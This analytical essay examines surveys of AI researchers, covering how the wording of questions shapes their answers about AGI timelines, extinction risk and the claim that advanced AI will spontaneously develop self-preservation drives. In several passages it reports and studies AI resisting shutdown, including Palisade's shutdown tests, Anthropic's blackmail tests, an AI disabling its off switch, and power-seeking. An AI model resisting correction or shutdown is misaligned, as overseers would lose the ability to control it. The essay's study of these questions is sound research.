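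These comparisons probably rest on only seven safety researchers, since all nine of their averages are whole numbers divided by seven. If two of them had each rated the self-preservation statement one point lower, the group's average would have been 3.43, almost the same as the academics'. The gap over the off switch is too large for such a small change to close, but seven people, mostly from one fellowship, can't represent safety researchers as a whole.

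### Tools and agents

Field also describes two clusters of beliefs that tended to go together. The "AI as controllable tool" cluster includes the statements that future AIs will have no goals, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who agreed with these tended to want AGI sooner and to know less about AI safety research. The "AI as uncontrollable agent" cluster includes the statements that self-preservation drives will emerge and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

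The beliefs in each cluster are less closely related than the cluster names suggest. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. At 0.25, answers to one question account for only about 6% of the variation in answers to the other. The clusters also group statements rather than people, so an engineer who expects a survival drive to emerge but believes an off switch would work holds one belief from each.

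Respondents with different attitudes to building AGI also differed widely on whether people could turn off an AI. Those who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the claim that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, while those who thought nobody should ever build AGI gave it 1.8. Some may have formed their view of the technology before deciding whether or when AGI should be built, and others may have done the reverse.

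Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AIs more capable than people), 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. That gap is probably too large to be chance. Among those who knew the term "instrumental convergence", 29% expected future AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest, but only about 23 people knew the term, so this gap could easily be chance.

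Even a real gap would not show that learning about the argument changes minds, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The reading exercise was a better test because Field assigned the texts at random. One was an excerpt by Stuart Russell on the dangers of misaligned AI, and another was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. But each text took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 for each of the four texts, so the exercise could have detected only a large effect.

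### What the 51% agreed to

The statement about self-preservation combines two drives, so respondents who expected only one had no accurate way to answer. For example, an AI might avoid shutdown until it had finished a calculation but have no drive to control anything else. A respondent who expected this could reasonably have agreed, disagreed or chosen the middle of the scale.

The word "spontaneously" seems to exclude drives that developers put in. It is less clear whether it excludes a habit that a model picks up from science fiction or from rewards for finishing tasks, because nobody intends such a habit but it does come from training. A researcher might have predicted the shutdown resistance that Palisade later found in language models, correctly attributed it to training on hard problems, and disagreed with the statement because they didn't consider a trained behavior spontaneous.

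"Sufficiently advanced" makes the statement hard to deny, because a supporter could always reply that a very capable AI with no wish to survive was not yet advanced enough. The phrase also leaves out anything the developers had done to prevent the drives. Omohundro made an exception for drives that somebody explicitly counteracts, so a respondent who fully accepted his argument might have hesitated over the unqualified word "will".

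Agreement also doesn't show how strong a drive respondents expected. The coffee robot that accepts a small delay to protect its off switch, but will not risk spilling the cup, has a self-preservation drive of a sort, and so does a machine that would kill to stay on. The 51% may include people who expected only a drive as weak as the robot's.

### How many had heard of the argument

Field's survey also asked AI experts how familiar they were with instrumental convergence, on a five-level scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Of the respondents, 21% knew the idea well or knew a fair amount about it, 16% knew a little, and 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it. The abstract misdescribes this result as only 21% having heard of the idea, and the survey is often cited for that claim.

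Among all respondents, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Among the academics, the figure was 70%. The published percentages do not separate the two answers, so at least 37% of all respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, and the true figure may be higher.

Since 51% of respondents agreed with the self-preservation statement and only 21% knew the term at all well, at least 30% agreed without knowing the term well. Some had probably worked out the reasoning for themselves, which takes no special training. Others may have been thinking of a survival instinct, or of films. The answers don't distinguish respondents who had read Bostrom from those who agreed because they thought clever things generally want to live, an idea that LeCun and Zador reject.

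### Russell's argument in the AI Impacts surveys

Many more researchers have responded to a passage that contains the instrumental argument. AI Impacts shows some of its respondents an extract from a 2014 text by Russell. He writes that the main concern with advanced AI is its ability to make high-quality decisions, not that it might become conscious. He claims that the goal people give a machine may not match human values, which are very hard to specify. He also claims that any sufficiently capable system "will prefer to ensure its own continued existence" and acquire resources, because this helps it succeed in its task.

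The extract ends by explaining that a machine told to optimise some things will often push everything else to extremes, like the genie who grants a wish exactly as worded. AI Impacts then asks whether the argument "points at an important problem". The answers for 2022 come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and those for 2023 from 1,322 respondents to the next round:

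| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 4% | 5% |
| Not an important problem | 14% | 9% |
| A moderately important problem | 24% | 32% |
| A very important problem | 37% | 41% |
| Among the most important problems in the field | 21% | 13% |

The share of respondents who rated the problem at least moderately important rose from 82% to 86%, while the share who rated it at least very important fell from 58% to 54%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents in both years rated the problem as more important than respondents in 2016 did.

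The survey found that 86% of AI researchers think Russell's argument points at an important problem, which does not show that they think a capable AI would try to survive. A researcher could reject Russell's claim about survival but accept his claim about goals. She might believe that a household robot would let anyone switch it off, but might flood the kitchen because its owner told it to keep the plants watered and never mentioned the floor. She should still say that the argument points at an important problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* itself summarizes the argument as the concern that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", which doesn't mention survival.

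A problem can also be important without being likely. An engineer may call a dam's collapse a very important problem while giving it a 1% chance. Conversely, a researcher who is sure that an advanced AI would resist shutdown might call this unimportant because he thinks such an AI is a century away or the solution is easy.

Answers to the follow-up questions suggest that timing or priorities affected how respondents saw the problem. In 2023, 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but AI Impacts reports that only 31% thought it was more valuable to work on today, and 30% thought it was less valuable. The corresponding figures for 2022 were 57%, 27% and 40%. None of these questions was about whether Russell's second claim was true.

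### Power and badly set goals

In 2023 AI Impacts also asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Between 649 and 667 people answered for each trait. "Take actions to attain power", which is closely related to self-preservation, was the only trait that the median respondent gave less than an even chance.

This result and Field's 51% can both be right, although this one looks more sceptical, especially as a single power-seeking system would have been enough. Field's statement had no deadline, while many of the AI Impacts respondents did not expect machines that could do every task until after 2043. "Attaining power" also suggests gaining something new. An agent that avoids being switched off counts as seeking power in the theorem of Turner and colleagues, but few people would say it was "attaining power".

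According to *Thousand Authors*, a set of class slides about the survey, respondents considered another trait, finding unexpected ways to achieve goals, among the most likely. An AI could do this by disabling an off switch to finish a task or by writing a clever proof, so the forecast doesn't show whether the unexpected methods will include resisting shutdown.

AI Impacts has also asked researchers how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Two of them involve powerful AI with the wrong goals. In the first, such systems reduce people's role in making decisions. In the second, a system whose goals are "not set right" causes a catastrophe, for example by developing and using weapons. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, 46% of researchers thought the first deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 43% thought the second did. 83% were worried about the spread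 of false information, such as deepfakes.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that its answers can't show whether respondents were concerned about a scenario because they thought it likely, because they thought it would be terrible, or both. The scenarios also don't specify how the AI keeps its position. A system with badly set goals might resist correction, but it might equally stay in charge because it is profitable and nobody tries to remove it.

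The Cybernews poll has a similar limitation. It asked whether an AI that can improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech reports that 30.4% found this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible. Most respondents, though, saw the major risks from AI in how people might use it and in its effects on society. A self-improving system that always obeyed a dictator could be extremely dangerous.

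### The Gates interviews

Interviews can show why people accept or reject the argument. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. Gates asked what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited in pursuing their goals, "and this is dangerous". Field later used 42 of the transcripts to write the nine survey statements, using Anthropic's Claude to pick out the main objections.

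The researchers were fairly evenly divided over whether the argument was valid. The most common objections were that developers would not give an advanced AI an objective that created such an incentive, and that people or other AI systems would supervise it and prevent any harm.

The objection about objectives challenges the instrumental argument itself: developers will make the AI care more about accepting correction than about finishing its task, or will give it a task that survival doesn't help. Thornley's theorem and the shutdown experiments concern whether developers can do this reliably. The objection about supervision can be true even if the AI does want to stay on, because good supervision could still contain it. Gates's question combined the incentive with the danger, so a researcher who accepted the incentive but trusted the supervision could end up among those who rejected the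 argument.

The results are rough in other ways too. One person, who knew what the study was about, did most of the sorting of answers into categories, and no colleague systematically checked the results. Gates also skipped some questions when a participant seemed unlikely to be interested, and few of the people invited agreed to take part.

Many participants seem not to have had settled opinions. When Gates contacted them again five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This result contrasts with Field's reading exercise, perhaps because a conversation lets people raise their own objections and hear a reply. A survey that takes a few minutes may therefore record first impressions of a subject that many respondents have hardly considered.

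These first impressions also predate most of the evidence from language models. Gates's participants spoke before ChatGPT existed, and AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024, before Anthropic's blackmail tests and Palisade's shutdown tests. Those results may have persuaded some researchers that the argument is right, while Rajamanoharan and Nanda's reply may have made others more sceptical.

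### Why the percentages cannot be multiplied

Surveys don't directly supply the two probabilities needed to estimate the chance of a superintelligence that preserves itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of its panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, but AGI need not be superintelligent. In Field's survey, 51% of respondents expected self-preservation drives, which is a share of respondents rather than a probability that such drives will appear. Multiplying the two figures to get about 41% therefore doesn't give a valid estimate.

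That number has no meaning, because the 80% is a probability and the 51% is a share of people. If the 51% who agreed were each 99% sure that the drives would emerge, and everyone else gave it a 50% chance, the average probability would be about 75%. If those who agreed gave it only a 55% chance, and everyone else gave it 5%, the average would be about 30%, even though the same share of people agreed. Multiplying the 80% by these averages gives 60% in the first case and 24% in the second, and Field's results don't favour either.

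The two figures also concern different machines. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI doesn't require superintelligence, while Field's respondents could imagine any system they considered sufficiently advanced. An expert might expect the drives to appear only in machines far more capable than those the panel was forecasting.

Multiplying a group's average answers to two questions can misstate its average forecast for both events together, even when the answers are probabilities about the same machine. Suppose one expert gives superintelligence a 90% chance of being built and, if it is built, a 90% chance of preserving itself, while another expert gives 10% for each. Their forecasts for both together are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging each question first gives 50% for each, and multiplying those averages gives 25%.

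Real experts probably differ in this way to some extent. In Gates's interviews, researchers who found the instrumental argument valid were more likely to think that advanced AI would be built. Multiplying the averages would then understate the average forecast that both happen. If the experts who expected superintelligence had instead thought it would be easy to switch off, multiplying would overstate that forecast.

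A survey could avoid these problems by asking each person for two probabilities: that people will build a superintelligence, and that the system, if built, will try to stop its operators from shutting it down. Analysts could multiply each person's two answers before averaging the results. The second question would have to say whether the developers had trained the system to accept shutdown, since an expert might reasonably answer 90% if they had not and 10% if they had.

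## How the wording of a question changes the answers

In 2023 *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked 1,714 researchers to forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which in AI Impacts' strict sense covers every task. It asked another 774 a nearly identical question about full automation of labour (FAOL), which covers every occupation. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same opinions. Their average forecasts reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2047 and of FAOL in 2116.

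### Every task and every occupation

The gap has appeared in all four rounds of the survey. The 2024 dates in this table come from Portfolio:

| Round | 50% year for every task | 50% year for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The question can even affect whether forecast dates move earlier or later over time. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for tasks moved one year earlier, while the date for occupations moved 28 years later.

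The predicted date for automating all occupations should not be later than the date for automating all tasks. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, deciding whether to operate, operating, and talking to families. If machines do every one of these better and more cheaply than people, the only work left is combining them, which is also a task. So once HLMI exists, FAOL should already exist or be very close. The definition of FAOL is also slightly easier to meet, because it requires only that the machines could be built.

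Respondents' other answers suggest that slow adoption was not the main reason they gave a later date for full automation of labour (FAOL). Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, and companies may take decades to adopt a machine that works. But AI Impacts told both groups to "think feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may have ignored this, because "full automation of labour" sounds like something that happens to a whole economy. Before considering all occupations, though, the same people judged four particular ones under the same definition, including retail salesperson. Among those who gave probabilities for fixed dates, the median respondent thought it 50% likely that machines could fully replace a retail salesperson by 2043. For all occupations, the median for that year was 2%. If respondents had been thinking of slow adoption,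 they should have expected it to delay the salesperson's replacement too.

AI Impacts also told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the FAOL group could allow for wars and economic collapse. The median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 30%, compared with 2% for FAOL, and the different instructions can explain only a little of that gap. Disruption alone would bring 30% down to 2% only if respondents thought there was about a 93% chance that a disaster would stop the research within 20 years.

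The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. After asking about the four particular occupations, AI Impacts asked the FAOL group to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and to say when that would happen. It then asked about all occupations. Someone who had just said that machines could not replace diplomats before 2150, for example, would contradict themselves by saying that machines could do every job by 2060. The HLMI group was not asked to think of a late occupation, and many of them may have pictured ordinary tasks rather than the hardest one.

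Respondents can easily underestimate how strict a condition the word "every" sets. If five difficult occupations each have an independent 80% chance of being automatable by a certain year, the chance that all five will be is only 33%. The same reasoning applies to tasks, but respondents first have to think of some difficult ones.

AI Impacts says it does not know what causes the gap, and Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey team is still unsure. The team could test the effect of question order by asking half of the HLMI group to name the hardest task before giving a date. If question order causes the gap, the later dates may be more careful, because they take account of hard cases that HLMI also includes. They might also be too late, since dwelling on the hardest case can make it look harder than it is.

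A third method gave a date close to the one for tasks. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If an area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, it would need another twenty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. But this is an estimate for a typical area of research, and HLMI requires even the slowest area to reach human level.

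Readers mostly hear about the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 results for AI Impacts, looked at 20 articles that cited them. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

AI Impacts also asks for each forecast in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents give the number of years until HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the fixed-years framing, they give the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both sets of answers are points on the same curve of probability over time, so a person with a settled opinion should produce the same forecast either way.

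Suppose a researcher in the fixed-probabilities group answers 5, 20 and 50 years, which were the median answers in 2023. She has said that HLMI is 50% likely within 20 years. Her probability for 10 years must lie between 10% and 50%, and a straight line between her answers puts it at about 23%. The same method gives about 77% for 40 years. Those are the answers she should have given if AI Impacts had put her in the other group. The median answers of the people who really were in that group were much lower:

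| Time from the survey | Chance of HLMI implied by her answers | Median answer in the fixed-years group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 23% | 10% |
| 20 years | 50% | 30% |
| 40 years | 77% | 50% |

When AI Impacts combined all the answers within each group, the forecast reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities group and after 34 years in the fixed-years group. The published date of 2047 combines these two forecasts, which correspond to about 2040 and about 2057.

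The effect also appears in questions about things other than HLMI. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, people who gave probabilities for fixed years consistently made later predictions than people who gave years for fixed probabilities. When asked about automating the job of retail salesperson, half of the fixed-years group gave a chance of 50% or less by 2043. Only about 15% of the other group named 2043 or later as the year for a 50% chance.

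One possible cause is that each framing suggests what a sensible answer looks like. Asking for the year in which HLMI becomes 90% likely implies that there is such a year. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that nobody will ever build it can't truthfully name one, but if she is asked for probabilities at fixed years, she can give answers that never exceed 70%. Some respondents seem to have coped by entering enormous numbers. The median answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years, but the average was about 457,000 years.

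Respondents may also have had no precise forecast in mind until someone asked for one. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 survey, the median times until full automation of labor was 10%, 50% and 90% likely were 50, 100 and 200 years. People who choose such round numbers are probably expressing a rough sense of "a long time", which the numbers in the question can easily influence.

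### Adamczewski's single forecast

Adamczewski argues that the questions about tasks and occupations cover the same thing, so the survey should have one headline result. He pooled the answers, giving the two questions equal weight. The combined forecast is a 20% chance that all tasks or occupations will be automated by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He recommends leaving out the middle date and telling people that full automation is unlikely by 2048 but probable by 2103.

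Adamczewski also replaced the average of the respondents' forecasts with the median. If three researchers give a 0%, 10% and 95% chance of automation by some year, the average is 35% and the median is 10%. The choice matters most for FAOL, because many respondents thought it almost impossible by 2100 and many others thought it almost certain, with fewer in between. With the average, a minority who give very low probabilities can keep the forecast low for centuries. By his calculation, the average forecast for FAOL does not reach 80% until 2843.

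How analysts fit a curve to each person's answers matters much less than the wording. The type of curve AI Impacts uses often can't pass through all three of a respondent's answers. One person gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. When Adamczewski used curves that match every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

His forecast is a useful correction for anyone who has heard only the 2047 date, but it does not show which question produced the better answers. He chose to weight the two questions equally, and giving more weight to the question about tasks would make the forecast earlier. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that pooling the two questions is an improvement, and he has very low confidence that the median is better than the average. He also raises a more basic objection, that people whose answers depend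 so heavily on the wording may not have a definite opinion to measure. He replies that AI Impacts already pools the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so anyone who rejects pooling on principle would have to reject the 2047 date too.

### "More than 25 years"

The same answers can also support opposite headlines. In 2016 Oren Etzioni asked the fellows of the AAAI, researchers the society had honoured for their contributions to the field, when they thought superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it in 1998, would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years" and 25% chose "never".

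Etzioni added the last two groups together and wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that for 92.5% of the respondents, superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. The article's headline denied that experts considered it a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that an expert could expect superintelligence in more than 25 years, as Russell himself had answered, and still be worried about it.

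Adding the 67.5% to the 7.5% instead shows that three-quarters of the fellows expected superintelligence eventually. Both sums are correct, and they differ because "more than 25 years" covers both people who expect superintelligence in 2045 and people who expect it in 3000. Müller and Bostrom's median respondent, who gave HLMI an even chance by 2040 and expected superintelligence to follow within 30 years, would probably have chosen that answer too.

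Dafoe and Russell have the stronger argument about risk. Etzioni asked only about timing, so his poll could not show whether the fellows thought superintelligence would be dangerous. A person can worry about something 40 years away, particularly if preparing for it might take that long. Etzioni's figures do support the narrower claim that in 2016 very few of these researchers thought superintelligence was close.

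The Cybernews poll of October 2026 used narrower time ranges. Playtech reports that 12.7% of its respondents thought superintelligence might take more than 25 years, compared with Etzioni's 67.5%. The definitions are similar, so wording probably explains little of the difference. Ten years of progress in AI is a more likely explanation, although Cybernews also set a much lower bar for who counted as an expert.

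### Shares of a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute mistakenly reported a 23% chance of rapid AI progress. The figure was a forecast of the share of panelists who would choose the rapid scenario. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected to the figure and knew of no way to derive a probability from such answers.

An expert who expects, on average, that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario could assign any probability from 0% to 46% to at least half of the panel choosing it. The probability is 0% if she is certain that the share will be exactly 23%. It is 46% if she sees a 46% chance that exactly half will choose the scenario and a 54% chance that nobody will, which also averages 23%.

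Asking about the panel's later opinion does make the predictions easier to check. There is no agreed way to measure "rapid progress", but in 2030 somebody can count how many panelists chose each scenario.

### Extinction and loss of control

AI Impacts asked about the worst outcomes in four ways. Every respondent divided 100% between five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each of them also received one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The medians and averages for 2023 come from AI Impacts:

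| What respondents judged | Median | Average | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The long-run effect of HLMI is "extremely bad" | 5% | 9% | 38% |

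The question about control is the closest to self-preservation, since a system that resisted shutdown would be hard to control. Its median answer was twice as high as the median for AI causing a catastrophe in any way. This looks illogical, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways it could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them together.

Most of that doubling comes from people's habit of answering in round numbers. Few respondents choose a figure between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from one to the other once half of them give 10% or more. For the general question 47% did so, and for the question about control 51% did, a difference small enough to be chance. The averages differ by about three percentage points, which is probably a real but modest effect. A specific story about losing control may be easier to imagine than "future AI advances".

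The same jump makes a change over time look larger than it was. Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

The 100-year limit lowered the estimates of risk slightly, as one would expect, because it excludes later catastrophes. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, thought it far-fetched but logically possible that much of the risk lay more than a century away.

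The average was lowest when respondents divided 100% between five outcomes. This is odd, because AI Impacts told them to assume that HLMI would exist, which should, if anything, make a catastrophe caused by AI more likely. Respondents may have given the worst outcome a lower probability because they had to leave room for four others. Some may also have thought that permanent disempowerment would be bad but not "extremely bad".

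According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 said that researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The headlines left out disempowerment, in which people might survive in comfort but no longer decide anything important. Grace concedes in the survey's FAQ that nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents gave to literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. Several respondents mentioned other kinds of disaster when they could answer in their own words.

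Asking people what worries them, without suggesting any answers, gives a very different impression. Portfolio reports that when another research team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers this way, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher could give extinction a 10% chance and still be more concerned about misinformation, which she sees every day. Reporting either figure alone makes researchers seem much more frightened, or much calmer, than the two figures together suggest.

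### Percentages and odds

The format of the answer has the most extreme effect of any wording change in this field. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, some respondents first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the probability of human extinction as "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. Their answers were nearly a million times lower, a reduction that would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

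If AI researchers are equally sensitive to the format, their 5% might mean only "very unlikely". Grace doubts this, because someone who believed the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to type a whole number would probably type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it is hard to believe they all meant tiny fractions of a percent. She also knows of only one study that has found such an effect, and says that people who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher probabilities than those who have not.

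Her reply is convincing about the 5%, but it does not show that percentages are the better format. Karger and colleagues changed both the form of the answer and the examples before it at the same time. The lightning example may have led people to think of extinction as a freak accident, much as naming a difficult occupation may have led researchers to expect automation later. Forecasts of HLMI are probably less affected, since most people understand an even chance equally well as 50% or as 1 in 2, though the 10% forecasts are more doubtful.

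### What wording does not explain

Some changes of wording make no difference. In 2023 AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research. It gave half of the respondents an extra example, about bias in AI systems, but their answers did not differ from those of the other half.

Wording also can't explain why the forecast dates have recently moved earlier, since AI Impacts has barely changed its questions. In 2023, even the framing with the later forecast gave 34 years, which was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

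Wording also doesn't explain most of the disagreement between individuals. Among researchers who received exactly the same question about HLMI in 2023, about one in seven expected a 50% chance of it within 7 years, and about as many expected reaching that chance to take 50 years or more. That sevenfold range is much wider than the twofold difference between the framings. Different kinds of expert can disagree just as much. When Karger and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction before 2100, the median answer was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

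The share of experts who say that advanced AI will never exist is harder to interpret, because few surveys have asked about it and each has done so differently:

| Survey | What respondents judged | How they could answer | Share who denied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | A machine that can do most professions as well as a typical person | The year for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, or "never" | "Never" for a 10% chance: 1%; for 50%: 4%; for 90%: 16% |
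| Etzioni, 2016 | An intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field | One of three periods, or "never" | 25% |
| AI Impacts, 2016–24 (HLMI) | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | Three years or three probabilities | No "never" option |
| AI Impacts, 2016–24 (FAOL) | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply | Three years or three probabilities | No "never" option |
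| AAAI, 2025 | AGI from scaling up current approaches | How likely it was | Did not ask; 76% doubted the method |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | An AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | The chance that most of the panel will agree it exists before 2100, and a year | Did not ask; the median chance was 80% |
| Cybernews, 2026 | A system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | A period, or that nobody can build it | 3.9% |

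Müller and Bostrom's respondents could name a year for a 10% chance and still answer "never" for a 90% chance, but Etzioni's could not give probabilities. A respondent who thought superintelligence had a 40% chance of ever arriving had to choose between a date and "never", and "never" was the more accurate choice. Some of the 25% who answered "never" probably had doubts of this kind and would have named a year for a 10% chance if Etzioni had asked for one.

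The definition may also explain part of the difference, since matching a typical person in most professions is easier than surpassing the best brains in practically every field. The AI Impacts results show that changing the definition can affect how many researchers see no chance of a milestone, as well as the dates they give. At least 15% of the researchers who gave probabilities for fixed years in 2023 thought there was no chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) within 50 years. Most of the comparable group asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) thought there was at least an even chance of it within 40 years.

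Etzioni asked when superintelligence would arrive, so a fellow who expected governments to ban it could have answered "never" while believing that engineers could build it. The 25% who gave that answer may therefore include some who thought superintelligence was possible. No other figure in the table concerns superintelligence itself.
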